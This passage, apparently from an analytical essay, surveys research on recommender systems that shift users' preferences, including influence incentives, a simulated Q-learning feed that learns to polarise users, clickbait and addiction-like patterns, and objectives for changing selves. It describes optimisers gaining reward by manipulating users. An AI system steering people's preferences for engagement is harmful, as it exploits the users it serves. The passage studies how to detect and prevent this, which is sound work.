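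The user in the earlier example picks A half the time when calm and 88% of the time when hooked. If she ignores the future and the penalty is too weak to distort the fit, the smallest rewards that explain her choices are 0 for both items when she is calm, and about 0.24 for A and −1.76 for B when she is hooked. Her average reward, weighted by how often she picks each item, is 0 in both states. It would be 0 in any other state too, whatever the recommender had done to her, because the penalty always shifts the rewards in a state until this average is zero.

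## What does maximising long-run reward do to the user's preferences?

A user's choices don't show whether she is better off calm or hooked. A platform that maximises engagement can still rank the two states, because it counts each click the same whatever state she is in. It ranks highest the state in which she clicks most.

### How changing a user can raise the score

Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning generally maximise total engagement, and that each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. Such a system therefore maximises something close to the real-time reward,

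E[Σₜ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)],

where θₜ is the user's cognitive state at step t. The system can increase this total by choosing what the user already likes, or by changing θ so that later recommendations score more highly.

Training can change a user's preferences without anyone intending it. Training makes a recommendation more likely if high total rewards tend to follow it. If showing Alice sports clips in March leads to more clicks in April, training will favour showing them, even if no engineer considered her tastes and no part of the program represents them.

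Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that maximises it alters the course of the user's reward functions, compared with a policy of always doing nothing. If ξ is the sequence θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, …, this means that

P(ξ | π*) ≠ P(ξ | π_noop) for every optimal policy π*.

The definition is broader than the everyday meaning of "incentive" because it includes side effects. If a designer rewards a system only for being unpredictable, and its random recommendations happen to change users, that counts as an influence incentive even though the changes don't increase the system's reward. The definition also requires specifying a policy of doing nothing, and it isn't clear what that would be for a feed, which has to show something.

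### When converting Bob pays

Carroll and colleagues' example of Bob and the conspiracy theories shows how the horizon matters. When Bob is a non-believer, he scores each showing of conspiracy content at −100 and being left alone at 10. When he is a believer, he scores a showing at 100 and being left alone at −100. One showing turns him into a believer, and one step of being left alone turns him back.

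Over H steps, a system that never shows him the content gets a total reward of 10H. A system that always shows it gets −100 at the first step and 100 at each later step, for a total of 100H − 200.

| Horizon | Never show the content | Always show the content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |
| 30 | 300 | 2,800 |

Converting Bob yields more total reward than leaving his preferences alone if the horizon is longer than two steps. The same trade-off applies to a system that has no fixed end and discounts future rewards. With these numbers, converting him yields more discounted reward if the discount factor γ is greater than 0.55.

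Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers and economists dispute whether we can add up rewards over time and whether we can compare the scores of Bob's two selves. Anyone who argues that the system should convert Bob if the numbers are right, just as a friend might drag him to an opera he would come to love, has to assume that we can do both. The comparison between selves affects the result. If we subtract 200 from both of the believer's scores, he still prefers seeing the content to being left alone by the same margin, but always showing it now yields −100 at every step, so converting him never increases total reward.

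Another possible reply is that if conversion were really so bad, Bob the non-believer would score it far below −100 when he had many years of belief ahead of him. Carroll and colleagues object that Bob the believer could then raise his own scores, and the two selves could keep escalating forever. This is a good reason not to treat reported scores as measurements of utility. But it does not protect users of an engagement-based system, which takes its scores from clicks without anyone having to defend them as a measure of anything.

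### A general result about long horizons

Carroll and colleagues prove that this pattern is more general. Suppose a user has two possible reward functions, for cognitive states θ₀ and θ₁, and starts in θ₀ with the external state s₀. A particular action changes her to θ₁ and leads to the external state s₁. Write r̄(π, s, θ) for the long-run average real-time reward of policy π from that starting point:

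r̄(π, s, θ) = lim (1/h) × (total real-time reward over h steps), as h → ∞.

Their Theorem 1 says that if some policy π satisfies

r̄(π, s₁, θ₁) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε,

where ε is a positive number and the maximum is over all policies π₀ that never change her, then maximising real-time reward creates an influence incentive once the horizon is long enough. In words, if the system can eventually get a higher average reward from the changed user than it could ever get from the original one, a system that plans far enough ahead will change her.

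The system may lose reward during the steps it takes to reach the point where it can change the user. The proof works because this loss doesn't grow with the horizon, while the gain from changing her does. If the system loses 1,000 units of engagement to change her and then gets 2 extra units at every step, it makes up the loss after 500 steps.

The theorem applies only when there are finitely many states, just two reward functions and no randomness, and the user can never change back. The last condition excludes anyone whose tastes drift back to a baseline. It also excludes Bob, who stops believing when the system leaves him alone, although the direct calculation gives the same answer for him.

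A longer horizon does not always strengthen the incentive to change the user. In one of Carroll and colleagues' constructed examples, a system must take two steps that reduce its reward to change the user, and the rewards from the changed user then decline steadily. Changing her is impossible with a horizon of one step and reduces total reward with horizons of two to five. It increases total reward with horizons of six to fifteen, but not with horizons of sixteen or more. In an even more contrived example, the best policy changes the user when the horizon is odd but not when it is even.

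The theorem doesn't show that all long-horizon recommenders change their users. Whether one does depends on whether some of its users would generate more reward after a change, which we would have to find out for each platform. The theorem also doesn't show that the change would be harmful. A music service that gradually taught someone to enjoy opera could meet every condition of the theorem.

### Short horizons and clickbait

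If planning ahead creates the incentive, an obvious remedy is to make recommenders myopic. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study a recommender judged by how accurately it predicts clicks. Its designers want it to make better predictions, but it could also become more accurate by making its users more predictable. This would be an *auto-induced distributional shift*, a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs.

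Myopia is attractive because designers don't have to list forbidden tactics. A system that ignores every reward after the next one gains nothing from making Alice easier to please next month, by any method. Krueger and colleagues argue more generally that managing incentives lets designers discourage whole classes of strategy without knowing exactly what those strategies would look like. A short horizon also rules out any strategy that takes longer than the horizon to carry out.

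But it can be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. Krueger and colleagues warn that changing the learning algorithm or how it is trained could expose hidden incentives. For example, a company might run several myopic rankers for six months and keep the one with the best engagement figures. None of the rankers plans ahead, but the company has selected for whatever raises engagement over six months, which could include changing the users. Krueger and colleagues' method for keeping such incentives hidden worked in simple test environments but not well in their content recommendation experiments.

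Myopia can also do harm that a longer horizon would prevent. In Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example, a user either trusts her feed or is disillusioned with it. Suppose that while she trusts it, a news story is worth 5 to her and clickbait is worth 8. A day of clickbait leaves her disillusioned, and the next day news is worth 1 and clickbait 0. A day of news restores her trust.

A myopic system shows her clickbait whenever she trusts the feed and news whenever she doesn't, so it gets a reward of 9 every two days, or 135 over thirty days. A system that always plans at least one day ahead shows her news every day and gets 150. If it is known that the thirtieth day is the last, the best plan is news for twenty-nine days and clickbait on the last, which gets 153. The myopic system keeps destroying the user's trust because it counts only the current day's reward, and the resulting loss comes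 the next day.

According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and its tests supported the idea. Changing the reward is another way to address the problem, as YouTube did earlier when it switched to expected watch time.

Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical platform that lengthens its recommender's planning horizon to get rid of clickbait, but the recommender then finds a strategy that makes users addicted. Shortening the horizon again would remove that strategy but bring back the clickbait. They conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence users.

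Removing the incentive to influence users' preferences wouldn't stop the influence either. A greedy recommender maximises only immediate reward, so its objective doesn't favour any particular future tastes for Alice. Under the mere-exposure rule, its recommendations still make her tastes converge on a single item.

### User tampering

Russell and others have argued that a recommender could learn to make its users more predictable. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) uses *causal influence diagrams* to show where that possibility comes from. Arrows in these diagrams connect the system's decisions, the variables they affect and the rewards.

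In one example, two students have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. One is interested in politics, and the other clicked because his friends were in the photographs. The platform has identical records for both, but the first student is more likely to click on an article about national politics. The diagram therefore needs a variable for the opinions and interests that the platform doesn't record.

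With this variable included, the system's actions can increase its reward along two kinds of path:

- recommendation → recorded clicks → reward
- recommendation → hidden preferences → later recorded clicks → reward

Designers want the system to use the upper path, but the reward doesn't distinguish between the two paths. Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering *learnable* if the system can affect the hidden preferences and doing so would increase its expected reward. They say a system *exploits* user tampering if, in some situation, its policy recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect later preferences.

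Separating the two is useful because training may never find a strategy that would have increased reward. But the definition of exploiting also covers behaviour that few people would call tampering. If clickbait had no effect on the user's trust, a far-sighted system would show it every day. It shows news instead because clickbait would reduce her trust, so by this definition the system exploits user tampering when it protects that trust. We can use the definition to tell whether a policy responds to its own effects on the user, but we have to judge separately whether the response is good for her.

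Kasirzadeh and Evans also explain why existing remedies for *reward tampering*, in which a system interferes with its own reward function, don't apply to recommenders. A recommender's reward function is a fixed rule that turns clicks into numbers. The user is part of the environment, so changing her preferences doesn't change the rule. Several remedies also require that the hidden variable, here the user's preferences, has no effect on what the system records. A recommender can't meet that requirement because the clicks it learns from depend on those preferences.

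One remedy that might still work is to estimate the user's preferences at the start and reward the system for the engagement that this estimate predicts, regardless of what she clicks on. The system would then gain no reward by changing her preferences, but if she became interested in politics on her own, it would keep recommending what she used to like.

### Learning to polarise simulated users

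To see whether an algorithm would exploit tampering, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a feed that recommends 30 articles to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. There are five types of user. A "strong left" user, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds, while a centrist starts with 40% for centrist articles and 20% for each of the others. Showing a left-wing or right-wing user an article from the opposite side raises their chance of clicking on articles from their own side later, to a maximum of 75%.

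The system learned by Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward that follows each action in each situation. It developed a three-stage strategy for left-wing users. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it inferred which side the user was on. For the next quarter, it mostly showed right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked on. It then mostly showed left-wing articles, which the user had become more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it showed centrist articles to centrists, whom it couldn't polarise. It used the same strategy on types of user that were absent from its training.

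The simulation shows that a standard algorithm can find such a strategy by itself, even one that requires giving up clicks for a while. Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into the simulated users, so the result isn't evidence that real feeds polarise people this way. They based the effect on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can harden people's opinions, but they acknowledge that their version is greatly simplified.

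The strategy also earned little more reward than a simple alternative, which recommended at random for the first ten steps and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, since the algorithm kept learning to polarise users when a safer policy would have done about as well. The result is also mildly encouraging, because a platform might be able to give up the strategy without losing much reward. The alternative still polarised users a little by accident, because about three of its ten random recommendations came from the opposite side.

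### Ignoring one path

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt proposed a more targeted remedy in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). Their method lets a system plan ahead but gives it no credit for rewards it gains by changing a delicate variable, such as the user's preferences. In the diagram, the system learns as if the arrow from recommendations to hidden preferences were missing. Designers have to specify how the preferences would have developed without the system's influence and use those preferences to score its recommendations.

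This works for Bob. He would have remained a non-believer if left alone, so each step scores −100 if he is shown the content and 10 if he isn't. The best policy is therefore never to show it to him, however long the horizon.

The same approach fails badly in the clickbait example. The user would have kept trusting the feed if it had shown only news, so the objective scores every day as if she still trusted it. Clickbait then scores 8 every day and news scores 5, so the system shows clickbait for thirty days. She actually gets 8 on the first day and nothing afterwards, for a total of 8. The myopic system achieves 135 because it changes what it shows once she is disillusioned.

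The approach gives the system no incentive either to change the user or to avoid changing her, so it is safe only if accidental changes are mostly harmless. Farquhar and his co-authors call a variable with this property *stable*. Carroll and colleagues (2024) note that their own simulated recommender doesn't appear to be a stable setting. A platform would also need to know how preferences would have developed without its influence, but it has no users it hasn't influenced.

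### Estimating and penalising preference shifts

Carroll and colleagues (2022) try to measure a policy's effects on preferences before deployment and penalise the effects that look suspicious. They represent a user's tastes at time t by the vector uₜ from the linear model. Nobody observes uₜ, so they train a neural network to estimate it from the slates the user has seen and the items she has chosen.

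Training assumes that users choose according to the logit rule and adjusts the network until its estimates predict the observed choices. The trained model can then be used to predict the effects of a new policy. At each step, the policy picks a slate, the model simulates the user's choice, and both are added to the user's history.

This method doesn't require anyone to specify how tastes change, so it is more flexible than models that assume mere exposure or biased assimilation. But it still assumes the choice rule. When Carroll and colleagues deliberately used a wrong rule, the estimates remained fairly good, but the predictions of choices became noticeably worse. A platform could therefore treat poor predictions as a warning. Good predictions would be less reassuring, since an observationally equivalent model would make them too.

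They then judge the shifts against two baselines. The simpler one is the user's initial tastes, u₀. Because penalising every departure from u₀ would treat all growth as damage, they add a "natural shift" baseline. Ideally, this would be how her tastes would develop if she could see and consider everything available. They approximate it with how her tastes would develop under a random recommender.

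Their measure adds together how much the user values the items she chooses by her current tastes, by her initial tastes and by the tastes she would have had under random recommendations. They test it on simulated users who partly choose their own preferences, following the theory of Bernheim and his co-authors. The users start with similar tastes, but those whose tastes move to one particular region choose more consistently, which lets a recommender get more engagement from them.

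Each policy interacted with 1,000 simulated users, with these average totals:

| Items valued by | Myopic | Reinforcement learning | Penalised myopic | Penalised reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current tastes | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Tastes under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

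The unpenalised reinforcement learning policy drove users' tastes towards one small region. It scored 35% worse than the myopic policy on the combined measure, and the myopic policy scored 40% worse than the penalised reinforcement learning policy. Judged by their initial tastes, users of the unpenalised reinforcement learning policy got slightly negative utility from what they chose.

These percentages depend heavily on the measure. On current engagement alone, ordinary reinforcement learning beats the myopic policy by 31%, which reverses their order. It would also beat the myopic policy overall if we gave current tastes more than about 2.9 times the weight of each of the others. The penalised policy wins partly because Carroll and colleagues trained it to maximise the same equally weighted sum they used to judge it.

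Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement from the penalty as slight, but engagement fell 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, and few companies would give up that much voluntarily. The penalised myopic policy is an interesting compromise because it did better than the ordinary myopic policy on all three components. However, they describe its behaviour as somewhat arbitrary, so it would be unwise to expect the same result elsewhere.

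All these figures come from simulated users whose true tastes the researchers knew. On a real platform, they would have to use the learned model both to train the policy and to evaluate it. When they tried this in the simulation, the model correctly ranked the penalised policy (true score 15.52) above the unpenalised one (3.36), but it estimated the unpenalised policy's score at 7.17, more than twice the true value. Overestimating a harmful policy this much matters if a platform wants to decide whether a single policy is safe to deploy.

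The natural-shift baseline is also open to question. A random feed can change people too, and in the simulation it moved users' tastes in the opposite direction from the other policies. Penalising departures from this baseline could discourage good changes. If a recommender helped Alice discover a lasting love of sport that she would never have found through a random feed, the measure could penalise that change.

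Carroll and colleagues chose the simulated environment so that a reinforcement learning system would act on its incentive to change users' preferences. Their results show that this can happen and that a penalty can reduce it, but not how often it would happen on a real platform. There, the preferences that yield the most reward may be too hard to bring about, or may yield hardly more than the ones users already have.

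### A habit-prone user

A recommender may also exploit the way a user learns habits. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, simulate a user who is learning at the same time as the recommender. The user values each action by

Q = βQ_plan + (1 − β)Q_habit,

where Q_plan comes from thinking through the consequences and Q_habit from how rewarding the action has been in the past. The number β sets how much weight she gives to planning.

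For example, suppose planning puts the value of opening the app at −2, because she expects to lose the evening, while habit puts it at 3. If β is 0.7, the combined value is −0.5 and she prefers an alternative worth 0. If β is 0.5, the combined value is 0.5 and she opens the app.

In the simulation, a brief visit has a 50% chance of turning into a prolonged one, which can have unpleasant after-effects. The standard recommender gets +1 when the user accepts a recommendation and −1 when she rejects one. Livella and colleagues ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user. With this recommender, most users for whom most content was addictive ended up repeatedly choosing short-term rewards over better long-term ones. Users for whom most content wasn't addictive gradually left the platform. Few users of either type settled into moderate use.

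The recommender in this study is a bandit algorithm that doesn't plan ahead, so the addiction-like behaviour doesn't depend on a long planning horizon. A system that responds only to what worked recently can sustain a bad habit if the user's own learning also contributes to it.

Livella and colleagues then added a module with the opposite reward, +1 when the user avoided content and −1 for prolonged use. This produced more moderate use, but many users eventually left. Slowing down the engagement module helped, as did letting both modules learn from every interaction. The latter version greatly reduced addiction-like behaviour in all groups, without sacrificing engagement, Livella and colleagues report.

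The paper is a three-page extended abstract about highly simplified users, and "addicted" in it describes a pattern of choices, with no clinical meaning. The opposing module also relies on the designers' judgement that prolonged use is bad. That assumption is reasonable in a simulation where the designers built in the after-effects themselves, but on a real platform the same module would discourage someone from finishing an excellent three-hour documentary.

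### What platforms are known to do

Some large platforms have used reinforcement learning. Ie and colleagues tested it in live experiments on YouTube. Kasirzadeh and Evans cite Facebook's 2018 publication on Horizon, its software platform for applying reinforcement learning. Carroll and colleagues (2024) cite a 2023 paper by Cai and co-authors on using reinforcement learning to bring users back to a short-video service that, going by the paper's title, has around a billion users.

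These publications show that long-horizon methods have been used outside the laboratory, but they don't establish how much of any current feed comes from those methods or how long a horizon they use. X's published scoring formula, for instance, is myopic in form, because it weights only predicted reactions to the post itself. But if the company chooses the weights by testing which ones keep people on X for longest, the choice of weights has a longer horizon than the ranking.

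A platform with a demonstrated incentive to change its users may still not be manipulating them. Its training may not produce a strategy that works, or users may not respond as the model predicts. A feed can also change people when nothing in its objective rewards the change. The experiment on X found that turning on the algorithm shifted some political opinions, but it didn't test whether those shifts increased engagement. They could be a by-product of showing people posts they were likely to react to. Carroll and colleagues regard it as an open question whether the reinforcement learning systems in use learn harmful long-term strategies.

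A platform could randomly assign users to a long-horizon or a myopic ranker for several months, using the same measure of engagement for both, and then show everyone the same slates. A lasting difference in choices between the groups would show that the horizon affects how the feed changes people. To find out whether those changes increased the long-horizon ranker's reward, the platform could train a copy in a simulation where recommendations don't affect later preferences, as Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition suggests, and look for recommendations that only the original makes. For a useful comparison, the simulation would have to remove changes of taste while keeping satiation and discovery, and the platform's data may not be enough to tell these effects apart.

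## Which preferences should a recommender serve if they change?

Suppose a platform knows the reward function R_θ for every inner state θ that a user could come to have, and how each recommendation would change her state. Its engineers still have to decide which of these reward functions the recommender should maximise. Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare eight answers and find a weakness in each. They conclude that the difficulty arises because preferences change, since it remains even when the user's preferences are known with certainty.

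### Normative ambiguity

Call the user in one inner state θ a *self*, and let that self judge every step of a policy π:

EU_θ(π) = E_π[Σₜ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)].

Bob's problem is normatively ambiguous because no single policy maximises EU_θ under both his preferences as a non-believer and his preferences as a believer. Over ten steps, never showing him conspiracy theories scores 100 under the first and −1,000 under the second, while always showing them scores −1,000 and 1,000 respectively.

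Only the selves that a user could become count towards ambiguity. These depend on how the system can influence her, so a persuasive recommender may face an ambiguity that a less persuasive one doesn't. For simplicity, Carroll and colleagues exclude states that people aspire to but can't reach, such as being perfectly informed. They say that including these would require even more value judgements.

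### Judging by the final preferences

One option is to let the user's last self judge everything. *Final reward* is

E[Σₜ R_θH(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)],

where θH is the state she ends in. The argument for it is hindsight. Someone who has finished a hard course can often judge it better than she could on the day she enrolled.

The problem with final reward is that the system can choose the preferences used to evaluate it. After one showing, Bob becomes a believer and scores that showing at 100. If the system leaves him alone, he scores the step at 10. Final reward therefore favours converting him even with a horizon of one step, whereas real-time reward favours it only with a horizon longer than two.

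Final reward can even favor an outcome that none of a user's selves prefer. Suppose a certain clip puts a user in an excited mood for one step, and in that mood she scores everything 20 points higher. When she is calm, she gives being left alone 5 and seeing the clip 0. When she is excited, she gives them 25 and 20. She would rather be left alone in either mood, so the problem isn't ambiguous. Leaving her alone for ten steps keeps her calm and scores 10 × 5 = 50. Leaving her alone for nine steps and showing the clip at the tenth scores 9 × 25 + 20 = 245, because she ends up excited and final reward scores all ten steps by her last mood. Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers to show a similar fault in real-time reward, and argue that a system should respect a preference that all of someone's selves share.

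### Judging by the initial preferences

*Initial reward* uses the first self throughout:

E[Σₜ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)].

The system isn't rewarded for making the user easier to please, because her later opinions don't count. If Bob is a non-believer when the system starts making recommendations to him, it leaves him alone.

If the recommender first learns his preferences when he is a believer, however, it keeps showing him conspiracy theories, and if he stopped believing them, it would convert him back. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Periodically relearning his preferences may not help, because as a believer he would ask for more of the same. They also describe Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot. If he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when the chatbot's designers learn his preferences, the chatbot may keep encouraging them even if he would have come to question them.

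Serving someone's initial preferences can also change them. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it and scores each step of that life at −10. Suppose a step is a day, and the ambitious Derek scores a day of poetry at 10 and a day of other work at 0. Over thirty days, the best policy according to his initial preferences is to make him a poet and keep encouraging him, for a total of 300. But he has those preferences only on the first day. If each day is scored by the preferences he has that day, the total is 10 − 29 × 10 = −280.

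Nothing in this objective rewards the assistant for making Derek hate poetry. He comes to hate it because he got what he wanted.

Final reward gives an odder result if Derek gives up poetry and recovers his ambition whenever the encouragement stops. The best policy is then to encourage him every day except the last, so that he ends the month approving of days he mostly hated.

In another example from the paper, a man aims to drink two units of water a day but always falls one short of his target. An assistant can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. He then drinks two, the amount he originally wanted, but his own score falls from −1 to −5.

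### Judging by the preferences she would have had anyway

*Natural-shift reward* allows preferences to develop, but only as they would have without the system:

E[Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | no system) R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)].

This avoids holding a forty-year-old to the tastes she had at fifteen. Carroll and his co-authors approximated this idea with random recommendations in their 2022 simulation.

Suppose that Alice, left to herself, would have a 30% chance of being a sports fan by June and a 70% chance of being a cook. As before, a cook values a recipe at 2 and a match at 0, and a fan values them at 1 and 3. In June, a recipe scores 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.7 and a match scores 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, so the system shows her recipes, even if she has become a fan entirely on her own. A more precise formula would use the preferences Alice would actually have developed without the system's influence, but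 those are much harder to estimate than a probability.

The objective doesn't help Derek either. He would have kept his ambition without the assistant, so the assistant makes him a poet. The objective also rules out helping people change in better ways than they would have managed alone.

### Trying not to influence her

*Constrained reward* maximises real-time reward, but only over policies that leave the course of the user's inner states exactly as it would have been:

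maximise E[Σₜ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)], subject to P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) = P(θ₀, θ₁, … | no system).

The system can then satisfy the user's current preferences without gaining anything by changing them. Unlike the algorithm that tries to keep tastes close to where they began, this approach also allows for changes that would have happened anyway.

In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues consider, the only policy the constraint favours is doing nothing. They point out that influence may be the whole purpose of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. In a feed, almost any slate has some effect on the person who sees it, so there may be no policy that satisfies the constraint exactly.

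*Myopic reward* makes the system ignore the future instead. At each step it chooses the action that maximises

E[R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)].

A myopic system has no reason to change its users for later gain, but it can still change them by accident. For example, it encourages the ambitious Derek to write, and it serves clickbait to readers who trust it.

It may also be less myopic than it looks. Carroll and colleagues consider a recommender that predicts how long the user's whole session will last after each possible recommendation, and picks the one with the longest predicted session. They cite YouTube's use of session watch time in 2016 as an example. The platform deploys this rule, collects new data, retrains the predictor and repeats.

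Each retraining estimates the long-run value of each recommendation under the current policy, and each new deployment then picks the recommendation with the highest estimate. Reinforcement learning theorists call this alternation *policy iteration*. With accurate enough estimates, it converges on the policy that a far-sighted planner would choose, even if nobody programs the system to plan ahead. In practice the estimates are rough, users change between rounds, and platforms filter and re-rank the results, so it is unclear how close real systems come to that policy.

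### One privileged self, or all of them

A designer who believes that one self has the best judgement can use *privileged reward*,

E[Σₜ R_θ*(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)],

where θ* might be the user when she is calm and well informed. If the designer is right about θ* and about its reward function, this is hard to argue with. But someone has to choose θ*, and the obvious choice can be wrong. In the clickbait example, the reader who trusts her feed prefers clickbait, while the disillusioned reader prefers news. Most people would rather be the trusting reader, but the disillusioned one's preferences produce the better feed. Serving θ* can also move the user away from it, as happens if the assistant privileges Derek's ambition.

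The last proposal avoids choosing by giving every self a veto. A policy π is *unambiguously desirable* if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every reachable θ.

Among the policies that pass, the designer picks one that is *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one self without being worse for another. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher. The future cook would prefer cooking and the future teacher would prefer teaching, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying stuck is the worst outcome. The system may therefore encourage either career.

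This rule allows influence when every self that might result from it approves. Such agreement is probably rare, and the more ways a system can change people, the more selves must approve. In Bob's case, the rule permits only inaction. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when a system has no unambiguously good actions available, its designers should ask whether to build it at all.

| Objective | Bob, starting as a non-believer | Derek, starting with his ambition | Does adding a constant to all of one self's scores matter? |
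|---|---|---|---|
| Final reward | Converts him | Makes him a poet until the last step | Yes |
| Initial reward | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | No |
| Natural-shift reward | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | No |
| Constrained reward | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | No |
| Myopic reward | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | No |
| Privileged reward | Depends on the self chosen | Depends on the self chosen | No |
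| Every self prefers it to inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | No |

### Whether it is good to be in a state

The last column of the table concerns the number c, which Alice's choices between items don't reveal. Adding 2 to the reward she gives every option as a cook can change what a real-time or final-reward system does to her, because the system can influence which self evaluates the options. The other objectives either use the same self's judgement throughout or fix in advance how much each self's judgement counts, so the extra 2 raises every policy's score equally and changes no decision.

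This looks like a big advantage for a platform that can't measure c. (Natural-shift and constrained reward still require a common unit, since multiplying one self's scores by ten would give it more say. The rule that gives every self a veto doesn't require even that.)

But being hooked might make a user miserable whatever she watches. Her misery would then be this kind of constant, so an objective that ignores constants couldn't count it. In the example of the man with the water target, all his selves would rather he drank two units than one, so the veto rule allows the assistant to make him anxious. Each self compares the two amounts from within its own state of mind, and none compares being anxious with being calm.

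### Two problems with the same mathematics

Diana, whom an AI trainer could nudge off the couch, has the same states, transitions and scores as Bob. Any objective in the table that leads the system to nudge the tired Diana would therefore also lead it to convert the non-believing Bob, as long as the objective prioritizes the corresponding self in each case.

That matters if it is right to nudge Diana and wrong to convert Bob. A designer could easily write a separate objective for each of these two cases. But as Carroll and colleagues point out, a social media feed may influence someone's hobbies, travel plans and choice of political party, and deciding all such cases in advance would be very hard.

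The example is less decisive than it first appears, because Carroll and colleagues themselves rate leaving Diana on the couch as roughly acceptable and nudging her as hard to assess. An objective that left both people alone would therefore do tolerably well. A child who hates learning to read but will later be glad that somebody insisted would contrast better with Bob, because leaving the child alone is clearly bad.

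### Preferences about changing

In a DR-MDP, R_θ scores what happens in the world but has no separate term for changes in a person's inner state. It therefore can't represent Bob's objection to coming to believe conspiracy theories separately from his objection to seeing them. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest letting reward functions evaluate such changes directly.

A *meta-preference* is a preference about how one's own preferences change. Matija Franklin, Hal Ashton and their co-authors drew attention to these in *Recognising the importance of preference change*. Meta-preferences could distinguish Diana from Bob. Diana is tired but may want to become someone who enjoys exercise, while Bob doesn't want to become a conspiracy theorist. People sometimes act on their meta-preferences. The participants who set limits on their own phone use were trying to control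 their later behavior.

A platform could identify meta-preferences by asking users about them, or by letting users choose between feeds that would change them in different ways. Both methods require users to predict what the change would be like. Their answers may also depend on when the platform asks. Bob, for example, may be delighted with his conversion once it has happened. Using only his earlier answer risks lock-in, and using only his later one brings back the problem with final reward.

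A stricter rule could require approval both before and after a change. This would rule out Bob's conversion but might allow Diana's exercise. However, a feed could lead Bob from mild distrust of officials to belief in conspiracy theories in twenty small steps, each of which he welcomed beforehand and endorsed afterwards. Judging the result by what he wanted at the start would catch this, but it would also rule out some slow changes that people are right to value.

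### Agreement between choices

The economists B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to judge what is good for a person whose choices conflict. They separate the options from the *ancillary conditions*, which are features of the situation, such as the time of day or the order of a list, that can affect a choice but aren't part of what is chosen. Option x ranks above option y only if, under all relevant conditions, the person never chooses y when x is available.

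Suppose Alice picks a film over a string of short clips at seven in the evening, but the clips over the film at midnight. The rule doesn't rank films against clips. If she picks the film over a string of adverts at both times, it ranks films above adverts. A recommender could confidently stop showing her the adverts, but it couldn't use the rule to decide what to show her at midnight.

To apply the rule, a platform needs to observe her choices under many conditions, decide which conditions are ancillary, and decide whether to exclude some choices as mistakes. Choices are also noisy. People in the kidney study sometimes departed from their usual answer to a repeated question, so a rule that allows no exceptions would rank very little unless the platform relaxed it.

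A recommender can also influence the evidence. If the feed gets Alice used to watching clips at every hour, she will consistently choose them, and a platform that used only recent data would rank clips above films. If the platform kept the old data, the conflict would remain and the rule would rank neither above the other.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object that deciding which conditions are ancillary takes a judgement from outside the theory of preferences, and they make the same objection to meta-preferences. They are right that choices alone don't supply this judgement. But this doesn't rule out either approach, since Armstrong and Mindermann showed that any inference about what people want needs some assumption of this kind.

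### Weighing one self against another

In the account that the philosopher Richard Pettigrew gives in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), a person making a decision evaluates each outcome by a weighted average of the utilities that her past, present and future selves assign to it. Some selves can have more weight than others.

Suppose Alice is deciding whether to become a sports fan. For simplicity, we ignore her past selves and give her present self a weight of w and her future self a weight of 1 − w. If she remains a cook and watches recipe videos, both selves value her evenings at 2. If she becomes a fan and watches matches, her present self values the evenings at 0 and her future self at 3, so the weighted average is 3(1 − w). The change is worthwhile only if w is less than one third.

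Adding 2 to all the cook's scores makes remaining a cook worth 4 and becoming a fan worth 2w + 3(1 − w) = 3 − w, so no weight could justify the change. To use this method, the platform must therefore know both the weights and the constants that choices between items do not determine.

The weights are easier to defend when Alice is deciding about her own life, because she can choose them herself. A recommender would have to get them from her, and it could affect them. For instance, a feed full of advice to live for the moment might lead her to give her future self less weight. The recommender also affects what her future self will be like, and so which preferences the weights apply to.

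### Limits on how far a feed can move someone

Since a feed can't avoid influencing people, another possibility is to limit how much it does so. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, want a system to maximise an estimate of a person's well-being over the whole period, subject to several constraints. They find the veto rule too conservative, because it would probably often recommend inaction. One of their own constraints compares the user's expected preferences under the system's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀:

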